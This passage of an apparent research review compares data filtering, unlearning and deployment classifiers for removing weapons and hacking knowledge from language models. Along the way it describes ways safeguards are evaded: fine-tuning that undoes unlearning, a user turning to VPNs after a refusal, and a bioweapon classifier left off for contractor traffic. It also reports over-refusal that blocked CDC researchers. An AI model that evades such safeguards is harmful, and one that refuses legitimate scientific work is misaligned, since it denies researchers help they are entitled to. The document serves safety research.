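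The library's usefulness would depend on how well a model can work from documents on a subject it wasn't trained on. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, even with a step-by-step explanation, models failed in more than a quarter of attempts on average, though these were small models and some of the problems had been hard for them before unlearning. A researcher may need a model that has been thoroughly trained on the subject. Rathi and Radford suggest training a separate version on the missing material for trusted users, while Roland and colleagues would keep the material in modules that the provider switches on for those users.

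## How much useful science is lost

A private library or a separate model for vetted scientists is worth building only if removal takes away something they need. Models usually lose little on tests of subjects far from biology. They lose more in the neighbouring sciences, so the loss a study measures depends heavily on how closely the harmless subjects it tests resemble the removed one.

### Anthropic's five harmless tests

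Chen and colleagues checked their filtered models on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge and natural science. The last of these consisted of MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. The researchers put the results on a scale where 1 means no change. For multiple-choice exams, the score is the share of the above-chance margin that survives filtering. For prose and code, they used perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse:

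score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

A model whose perplexity on code rose by 3% would therefore score 0.97.

The researchers then varied the filter's threshold and plotted the score on each harmless test against the score on WMDP's hazard-related questions. An overly aggressive filter mainly hurt the natural science score, so they used that score to choose between filters. The filter they chose did not seem to hurt prose, code, general knowledge or natural science. Mathematics got worse at some thresholds and better at others, which is probably noise, since there is no obvious reason why removing text about weapons would improve mathematics. At the threshold that cut the above-chance WMDP score by a third, none of the five scores fell significantly.

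This is a good result, but it comes from a mild filter and a model that had little specialised science to lose. The researchers also drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool to keep the number of training documents equal. A developer that already trains on all the good text it can find would have no spare text to replace what the filter removed.

### Replacing what the filter removes

O'Brien and colleagues used much broader filters. The table shows their models' scores on MMLU and LAMBADA (a test of predicting the last word of a passage), and their average score across four general tests, which are these two and two tests of everyday reasoning.

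| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | MMLU | LAMBADA | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.92% | 47.08% | 56.05% |
| Keywords (strong filter) | Keywords | 43.21% | 47.29% | 55.53% |
| Keywords (weak filter) | Keywords and classifier | 44.82% | 54.05% | 57.88% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 43.91% | 51.81% | 57.37% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 43.16% | 48.86% | 56.22% |

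MMLU is the only one of the four benchmarks that tests academic knowledge. Both models whose annealing data was filtered with the keyword list alone lost about 1.7 points on it, or 9% of their above-chance score, while the weak filter lowered the score by a tenth of a point. Filtering looks harmless or even helpful on the averages, but nearly all of the weak filter's gain comes from a seven-point jump on LAMBADA. That benchmark has nothing to do with biology, and the jump may just reflect variation between training runs.

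Kyle O'Brien has since said in a public comment that the filters brought WMDP scores close to random without notably degrading MMLU biology, which suggests that a model can keep a college-level understanding of the subject. But the high-school and college biology exams have only 454 questions in total, so luck can easily move a score by two points, and a loss of that size could go unnoticed.

He also said that the choice of replacement text was subtle but important. Replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that biology makes up 10% of a corpus and a filter removes half of that biology. If the developer fills the gap with more of whatever is left, biology's share falls to about 5%, and the model gets worse at photosynthesis and genetics as well as at dangerous virology. Filling the gap with harmless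 biology keeps the share at 10%.

The weak filter's annealing data had replacements of this kind, unlike the strong filter's. The two models had the same pretraining data, so the 1.6-point difference between their MMLU scores must come from annealing or from chance. But it doesn't isolate the effect of replacement, because the weak filter also removed about half as many annealing documents.

Replacement restores the amount of biology text but not the particular facts that the filter removed. More text on cell division won't teach a model how a virus enters a cell. The team's score for harmless biology leaves out virology, so it would not reveal that loss.

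### Four methods on the same models

Scores from different teams are hard to compare because each team uses its own models and exams. Glarou and Jaggi applied four methods to models of the same design. Medicine was the subject to remove, and biology was the closest subject to protect. The table shows how much each method raised the loss on correct exam answers in models with 1.03 billion weights, compared with no filtering. The last column shows the increase for biology divided by the increase for medicine.

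| Method | Biology | Medicine | Biology cost per unit of medicine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.35 |
| Token removal | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.33 |
| Document filter and RMU | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.24 |
| DETER | +0.59 | +4.09 | 0.14 |

Loss is −log p, so these rises correspond to drops in probability. After document filtering, the model assigned each token of a correct biology answer, on a geometric average, 64% of the probability the unfiltered model did. The figure was 55% for DETER, 36% for token removal and 32% for RMU.

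DETER, which trains against some of the removed text during pretraining, has by far the lowest ratio. It also has the lowest at the three smaller sizes, where RMU is always second lowest and the two filters have higher ratios that are close to each other.

RMU and DETER both started from document-filtered data, so these figures exclude the filter's share of the loss. RMU added 0.69 to the biology loss and 3.42 to the medical loss. DETER's suppression added less, 0.15 to the biology loss and 2.82 to the medical loss. The filter caused the other three-quarters of DETER's total increase in biology loss.

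Glarou and Jaggi deliberately made that filter broad enough to catch 99% of medical documents, so only 45% of the documents it removed were medical. A more balanced threshold would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. A better classifier could reduce the loss of biology knowledge from every method that begins with a document filter.

The settings at the largest size also favour DETER, because Glarou and Jaggi weakened its suppression there and made the token filter stricter. At 521 million weights, before they changed the settings, the two methods did almost the same damage to biology (0.70 and 0.72), but DETER did nearly twice as much damage to medicine as the token filter.

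### What the ratio can and cannot show

For a hosted model, which users can question but not retrain, the ratio is a reasonable first guide to how selectively a method works. It can't reliably predict the damage at other settings, because the main comparison has only one setting per method at each size, and the damage to biology may not grow in proportion to the damage to medicine. If a developer were satisfied with the document filter's effect on medicine, the damage to biology would be 0.44, the lowest total in the table, even though the filter has the worst ratio.

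The ratio is more misleading for open-weight models. RMU and DETER can drive the medical loss far above that of a model that simply never learned medicine, and some of that excess disappears as soon as someone trains the model further. Glarou and Jaggi tested the 521-million-weight models again at the point where each had caught up with the unfiltered model on medical papers. Legitimate users bear the biology loss from the day of release, but only the medical loss that survives an attack offers lasting protection. Dividing the first by the second gives a different ranking:

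| Method | Biology loss at release | Medical loss at release | Medical loss after the attack | Biology cost per unit of lasting medical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | +0.42 | +1.37 | +1.54 | 0.27 |
| Token removal | +0.73 | +2.64 | +2.34 | 0.31 |
| Document filter and RMU | +1.12 | +5.35 | +1.63 | 0.69 |
| DETER | +0.80 | +5.33 | +2.32 | 0.34 |

RMU is now the worst choice by a wide margin, because it did hardly more lasting damage to the model's knowledge of medicine than the filter underneath it but lost almost three times as much biology. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DETER, which took about 13 times as much training as the document filter to reach this point and would look better after equal amounts of training.

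The choice of test matters even more. Glarou and Jaggi also measured how well the models with 113 million weights predicted ordinary scientific text, using abstracts of biology preprints and medical papers. The document filter harmed biology 1.29 times as much as medicine, and DETER harmed it 1.11 times as much. On exam answers, both methods harmed biology less than medicine at the same model size, with ratios of 0.35 for the filter and 0.26 for DETER. Perhaps the filter removed so much technical writing that the models became worse at research prose of any kind. DETER had the lower ratio on both tests.

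General tests can miss such damage. In the variant of DETER where learning and suppression shared one record of past gradients, the loss on general text barely changed, but the loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6, which made the model useless for biology. With separate records, the loss on biology abstracts rose by 0.57.

Making a model more resistant to retraining can also remove more of its biology knowledge. When Glarou and Jaggi started the suppression 60% of the way through pretraining instead of at the beginning, the 521-million-weight model took 16 times as much text to retrain as a filtered one, up from 13.5 times, and its biology loss rose from 0.70 to 1.02.

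None of these numbers applies directly to weapons. The filter removed a fifth of the tokens in the corpus, whereas text that would help someone build a weapon is much rarer, so an accurate filter for it might remove far less useful science. But a dangerous virology paper resembles a harmless one more closely than a cardiology textbook resembles a botany textbook, so accurate filtering could be harder.

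### Why Anthropic did not rely on filtering

The strongest public argument that filtering removes too much useful science is in a 2026 post by Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, a developer that has tried filtering. He is not the Wei of the Evo 2 study.

He objects that a filter has to be either too narrow to work or too broad to be worth it. Removing only information directly about chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on the models' abilities in those fields, and broader filtering had mixed results. He wrote that more research might have improved the results, but that this would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. Anthropic was not sure that the reduction in risk would outweigh the loss to beneficial life sciences work. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their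 own research with tools, and said that Anthropic preferred classifiers because they are easier to update. He did not rule out filtering for subjects with little legitimate use.

The first half of this argument fits Anthropic's published experiment, in which a fairly targeted filter left two-thirds of the above-chance WMDP score in place. The second half is a forecast, and the post gives no figures for it.

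O'Brien replied that accounts from people inside the leading companies are useful, but that other researchers need more evidence before they change their minds about filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, whether its filter was a keyword list or had several stages, and whether its tests were textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts. He also asked how much neighbouring dual-use knowledge the models had lost for each reduction in dangerous ability. If they had lost a lot, he wanted to know whether Anthropic had tried to make up for it by training further on safe data or by replacing the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects.

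The question of what replaced the removed text matters most for judging how much useful science is lost. If Anthropic used ordinary web text, some of the loss it feared was avoidable. If it used harmless biology and chemistry and the models still got much worse at science, Jerry Wei's case is considerably stronger than the published results suggest.

O'Brien's results count against the forecast, but less than they seem to. His team's models kept their college-level biology despite broad filtering. However, with 6.9 billion weights, they never had the more advanced abilities that a company selling to drug developers cares about. Jerry Wei was also applying a much stricter standard, that a leading model be truly unhelpful with weapons rather than just score low on a multiple-choice test. O'Brien himself expects simple filtering to struggle to remove knowledge precisely. Broad filtering may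 well preserve college-level biology while ruining more specialized knowledge.

### One model for the public and one for registered scientists

O'Brien proposes to solve that problem by serving different users with different models. The developer would pretrain a model on filtered data, complete midtraining and then make two copies. The first would go through ordinary post-training and serve more than 99% of users. He guesses that it might be useful up to about the first year of a PhD. The second would train further on the text the filter had removed, along with any other sensitive dual-use material, before its own post-training. Only people who had registered in advance, such as biologists, could use it.

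Both copies share the expensive part of training. The scheme also benefits from a weakness of filtering, since further training can restore what a filter left out, as it did almost completely in the protein models. But nobody has shown that a large language model trained on virology so late would be as good at it as one trained on it throughout.

The proposal assumes that dual-use knowledge benefits a fairly small group of scientists and that the danger comes from the general public. The second assumption is doubtful. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports five cases, described by Anthropic, in which researchers tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous biology. One user, affiliated with a military research institute, wanted help with a grant application for work that would make a virus more transmissible. People like this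 might well pass a credential check.

Whoever runs the register would therefore have to consider what applicants intend to do as well as who they are. Anthropic says intent is inherently hard to identify, because work on vaccines and treatments often uses the same methods as work on harmful pathogens. It did not name the researchers it had blocked because it feared jeopardising legitimate research. Even so, a register would limit access to known people, which would make misuse easier to investigate.

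The scheme only works for hosted models, because registration would mean nothing once anyone published or stole the second copy's weights.

### Scientists refused by mistake

Leaving the knowledge in the model also hinders science, because the developer then has to refuse dangerous requests, and some people it turns away have good reasons for asking. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, says Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, based on the same investigation, says the researchers were trying to work with information about a pathogen.

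A single case can't show how often this happens, but it is some evidence against the view that refusals mainly inconvenience hobbyists. Claude isn't the only model with this problem, since the model that Lee, Han and Yun gave ordinary refusal training also refused more than half of its virology exam questions.

AI companies differ in how much over-refusal they accept. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said the company accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution", as quoted in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. According to Leong, Claude Fable 5 rejects dual-use biology questions entirely. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to let models refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers depend on the answers.

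A scientist who gets a refusal at least knows that the model hasn't helped. A filtered model may instead give a wrong answer, as Rathi and Radford's did when it called a blood clot an infection, and a user outside their own specialty might not notice. But a filtered model can still read a paper that a scientist pastes into the prompt, whereas a classifier that blocks the whole subject will probably block the paper too. Researchers in an outbreak often have their own data on the pathogen, so they might get more help from a filtered model than from one that knows more about the pathogen but refuses to discuss it.

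Refusals are much easier to correct than gaps left by filtering. A company that learns it has blocked the CDC can exempt the agency's account the same day, but a filtered model would need further training before it could supply the missing knowledge itself.

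## What each method costs, and what developers have chosen

Filtering adds little to the computation needed for training. For most developers, the larger drawback is probably that they can't easily change the filter's effects after training.

### The price of running a filter

O'Brien and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations their filter needed. The version that needed the most used the keyword list and the classifier in both stages of training. It took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, which added 0.83% to the 3.14 × 10²² needed to train one model. About 70% of the filter's computing went on preparation, mainly on having Llama models write and label examples for the classifier, and the rest went on checking the documents. The weak filter added 0.61%, because it used the keyword list alone on the pretraining data.

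The filter looks more expensive when measured in chip time. The filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. At $4 an hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues assume for their protein models, that comes to about $11,500. At the speed they assume, 34% of peak, training one of the language models would take about 26,000 chip-hours and cost $104,000. By this measure, filtering cost about 11% as much as training, so the chips must have been running far below full speed during filtering. One likely reason is the keyword matching, which runs on ordinary processors. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their count because it takes so little computation, but the H100s may have sat idle while it ran.

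Filtering becomes relatively cheaper as models grow. A classifier with q weights needs about 2q operations to read a token, and training a model with P weights took about 8.32P operations per token in this study. If the classifier reads the whole corpus once, then

classifier cost / training cost ≈ 2q / 8.32P

Running Llama 3.3 70B on every document would have taken more than twice as much compute as training a model with 6.9 billion weights, so O'Brien and colleagues needed a first step that used little compute. For a model that uses a trillion weights on each token, running Llama on the same data would add less than 2% to the training compute. The largest developers could therefore use much better classifiers than those in the published experiments, and they could use the filtered corpus for several models.

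Labelling can cost more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues took their expert-labelled papers from WMDP, whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. A developer that wanted to filter another subject as carefully would need a new set of expert-labelled papers before training began.

### Changing a safeguard later

If a subject starts to look dangerous after training, or the filter missed something, the developer has to train again. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, retraining would take about 120 times as much computing as the filter did and cost $104,000, which a small research group might be able to afford. Retraining a leading model would cost far more. Suppose a model uses 104 billion weights on each token, as the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro does, and trains on 20 trillion tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration. At six operations per weight per token and the same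 chip price, one pretraining run would cost about $41 million.

A developer who notices the problem halfway through training can still start filtering, but filtering was much less effective in Rathi and Radford's experiments when it started late.

The table compares the methods on what they need and on how a developer would add a new subject.

| Method | Extra computing | Labelled text | Adding a subject later |
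|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | Under 1% of training | Enough to train a classifier for the whole corpus | Train a new model |
| DETER | About 2% of training, plus the filter | The same as for a filter | Train a new model |
| Gradient routing | Little beyond one ordinary run | Much of the corpus, though some labels can be missing | Train a new model |
| Unlearning | A short run on a tiny fraction of the pretraining text | A forget set | Repeat the short run |
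| Unlearning, then distillation with UNDO | Roughly 80–107% of a new filtered run | A forget set | Repeat both steps |
| Deployment classifier | Some on every request | Examples of requests and answers | Retrain the classifier |

Unlearning is the cheapest way to change the weights, but the developer has to repeat it, and check again for side effects, with each new version of a model. Ordinary further training can also undo it, as when training on Wikipedia articles reversed circuit breaking. Once an open-weight model is released, a revised version does not prevent misuse of the old one, because people can keep using the copies they have.

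A classifier runs for as long as the company offers the model. If it has a twentieth as many weights as the model it monitors and processes each token once, it adds about 5% to the computing for every token, and the total can eventually be many times the computing needed to filter the training data. The company also has to pay people to investigate what the classifier flags.

An advantage of a classifier is that the company can revise it without changing the language model. Claude Fable 5's first biology classifier blocked too many harmless requests, so Anthropic rewrote the constitution that defines what the classifier should block and described the permitted uses in detail. As *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains, the company asked experts inside and outside Anthropic for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked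 that the new version still caught harmful and dual-use research.

### A classifier for nuclear weapons

Most public work on removal concerns biology, but Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) have also built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency's staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish weapons work from questions about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA had written the list to avoid revealing classified information.

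Anthropic used the list to generate hundreds of test prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning ones, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning:

(1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

Real traffic is almost entirely harmless, but the test included few harmless prompts. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would have a one-in-five chance of flagging none of those 80, yet it would raise 20,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

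The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. In a second step, a model summarised several flagged conversations together and identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

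A pretraining filter for nuclear weapons would face the same obstacle, because a private company can't easily find out which documents matter when some of the relevant information is classified. With a classifier, the company and the agency could test and correct it over several rounds. A developer could improve a filter in the same way before training, but couldn't apply what it later learned from users to a model it had already trained.

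### From filtering to classifiers at Anthropic

Anthropic seems to have tried filtering on a major model before it came to rely on classifiers. A commenter discussing Jerry Wei's post wrote that the company had filtered some CBRN material for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the company's threshold for giving serious help to people with basic training. The commenter said the model did not end up clearly below that threshold, but didn't describe what the filter removed.

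The second half of this account matches what Anthropic announced in May 2025. The company said it "could not rule out" that Opus 4 could significantly assist such people, as quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, and it applied stricter protections as a precaution. The filter may still have removed a lot of the relevant knowledge, since a model can lose much of it without the company being able to rule out the risk. But a company that needs the stricter protections with or without a filter has less reason to accept the filter's drawbacks, and Wei has since argued that a filter broad enough to work would remove too much science.

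Developers that rely on classifiers have to keep them running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no checks that could have stopped even a low-skilled attacker.

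A setting intended for internal use caused the problem by turning off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody at Anthropic received a warning. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. People then read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the tests. They found no clearly malicious use, only a handful of conversations that might have been dual-use, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*.

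That is fairly reassuring about what happened, provided Sonnet 5 correctly identified what it was searching for, but less so about the safeguard. The company concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind had become more likely, and it raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from very low to low but not negligible. Clubic describes a second lapse, in which contractors at a data-labelling firm obtained a key that gave them access, outside their assigned work, to an unreleased model called Mythos Preview.

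Once a model has finished training, nobody can switch off its data filter by mistake. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering may also help protect hosted models because classifiers are unlikely to stop every attack. But developers can make mistakes when filtering too. In the same risk report, Anthropic published comments by Claude Mythos 5 on another section. According to Clubic, one was that a mechanism for keeping certain AI alignment research out of the training data had failed several times. Anthropic could fix the contractors' access by changing settings, but after a filtering failure the text has already shaped the model's weights.

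Classifiers also help a company identify who is asking. In May 2026, they flagged the grant application from the user at a military research institute, which concerned the chikungunya virus. Claude refused to help, and the user turned to VPNs (services that hide a user's location) to reach less restricted models, as Leong reports. Anthropic's responses to such cases included banning accounts, blocking networks of proxies and limiting suspicious accounts to older and weaker models. The company says in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) that it shares what it learns with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. A model without the relevant knowledge would have given this user less help, but it would not have alerted anyone.

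### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI could not rely on a classifier when it released gpt-oss in August 2025, because anyone could download the weights and run the model without one. According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI instead filtered the pretraining data, reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, a hosted model. A company can therefore reuse a filter for later models and do most of the preparation only once.

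When deciding whether to release the model, OpenAI looked at the version that Wallace and colleagues had trained to be as capable as possible in biology, rather than at the filter, and compared that version with models people could already use. Overall it did no better than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High level for biology, and it added at most slightly to what other open-weight models could do. OpenAI counted this in favour of release.

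This test has an advantage over measuring a filter's effect on WMDP because it assesses what an attacker would end up with rather than which safeguard failed. But the result holds only for the attack OpenAI could carry out in 2025. An attacker in late 2026 can apply better training methods and tools to the same weights. The comparison with existing models also provides little evidence about whether those models were safe to release.

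Google DeepMind filters the training data for Gemini 4 Argon, which it hosts, but doesn't say how much the filter contributes. This shows that a leading company considers filtering worth doing, but other developers have nothing to copy.

In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, its best-documented open-weight release, Meta describes removing websites with a lot of personal information, adult content or other material it ranked as harmful. Such filters work on whole websites and would leave journal articles about virology in place. Meta also ran an uplift study on chemical and biological weapons, using a model far weaker than today's. People with the model did not plan attacks significantly better than people with only a search engine.

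### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the data

The largest published comparison of a model with and without filtering comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, and concerns hacking. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them on each token. In total, it has about 400 times as many weights as O'Brien and colleagues' models. Moonshot launched the model on its own service in October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports.

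During development, Moonshot noticed that its model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security content in the general midtraining data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

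It then tested the released model and a version trained without the removal. Each model received the source code and a working copy of a program, along with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The table shows the scores on this in-house test, including those of two other open-weight models listed in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

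| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, with filtering | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without filtering | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. A model can't pass this test by guessing, so the scores, unlike those on WMDP, need no correction for chance. The accounts of the launch don't include the number of tasks, so it's unclear how much of the 9.5-point gap could be luck.

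The difference is smaller still for an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose, as a simplification, that all the tasks are equally hard and that each attempt is independent. A model that solves a share s of tasks within three attempts then succeeds on a single attempt with probability

p = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/3)

This gives 54% without filtering and 43% with it. At those rates, the filtered model would need four or five attempts to match the unfiltered model's score after three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the filtered model may never solve some of them, so filtering could hinder an attacker more than these figures suggest.

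The effect was modest partly because Moonshot intervened late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Hacking is also closely tied to programming, which Moonshot wanted the model to do as well as possible. Most of the knowledge needed to attack the Linux kernel, for example, is also needed to repair it. Knowledge of particular pathogens depends more on facts that appear in a limited number of documents, which should make it easier to filter, so the result is a poor guide to how well early filtering would work for biology. It is good evidence that a developer can't remove an ability from a large model just by leaving the most obvious training data out of the last stages.

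Moonshot's comparison doesn't cover CBRN weapons. The accounts by Maier, Metro Libre and The Indian Express give scores for programming, finance, general knowledge and hacking, but none for biology or chemistry. They also don't describe any attempt to train the hacking skills back in, so the comparison measures what the filter removed but not how long the removal would last.

Moonshot defended the release by telling reporters that it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", The Indian Express reports. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

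The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government AI institutes, supports the first claim for the previous model. It found that K3 performed significantly below the newest leading models. But a developer that only promises to stay behind the frontier can release more capable models as the frontier advances. The British institute had put the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If every open-weight developer follows Moonshot's rule, anything a closed model can do will be available for download within a year, whether or not developers filter their training data. Anthropic and OpenAI consider their current models dangerous enough in biology to need special protection, and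 the rule would permit the release of an open model as dangerous as theirs were a few months earlier.

### What official guidance asks

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code from July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It lists CBRN weapons among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. Its first example of a suitable safeguard is filtering and cleaning the training data. Others include monitoring requests and answers, training models to refuse, and giving access in stages. The code doesn't require any one of them.

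The code calls for safeguards that withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, and that suit the way the developer releases the model. This is the part of the code that most burdens open-weight developers. Refusal training alone would not meet this standard, nor would unlearning methods that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo. Filtering comes closer, although undoing much of its effect on a small model costs about $50. The code does not specify how much resistance is enough. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta declined.

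The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of researchers writes for governments, summarises evidence but doesn't tell developers what to do. The 2026 edition states that filtering suits broad domains of knowledge better than narrow behaviours, which favours using it for CBRN. In a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote, the 2025 edition warns that developers can't recall open weights after release.

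### Why hosted and open-weight developers choose differently

A company that hosts its model can use classifiers, watch for misuse and correct its mistakes, so under normal conditions it gains relatively little from a filter. It also has customers in drug development and medicine who would notice the missing knowledge. Keeping all the knowledge in one set of weights lets it sell a restricted version to the public and an open one to vetted laboratories, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. Filtering helps such a company mainly if its weights are stolen or its own safeguards lapse. The value of that protection depends on how likely the company thinks those events are, and the contractor episode is a reason to consider them more likely than Anthropic once did.

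An open-weight developer has only the safeguards it can build into the weights. Of these, filtering has lasted longest in tests, and it adds little computing. The developer has to get the filtering right before release, because it can't learn from misuse it never sees or correct copies of the model that others have downloaded.

Despite these reasons to filter, open-weight developers have a commercial interest in not doing so. They compete largely on published test scores, and a filter that lowers the score in chemistry or biology hurts them immediately, while the harm it prevents would fall on other people. Moonshot's choice was relatively easy because it could remove hacking exercises and still advertise a programming score within a point of Claude Opus 5.5's. A developer that wanted to do the same for biology would have to show that the model was still good at the harmless parts of the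 subject, and would need a private test of the dangerous parts, which few companies outside the largest have.

People who want to fine-tune a model or run it privately also have little choice but to use open weights. Some of them, such as a hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company, may have good reasons to want the biology left in. A developer that hosts its model could give that hospital's researchers special access to an unrestricted version, but a developer that releases its weights has to decide once, for every user, whether to include the knowledge.
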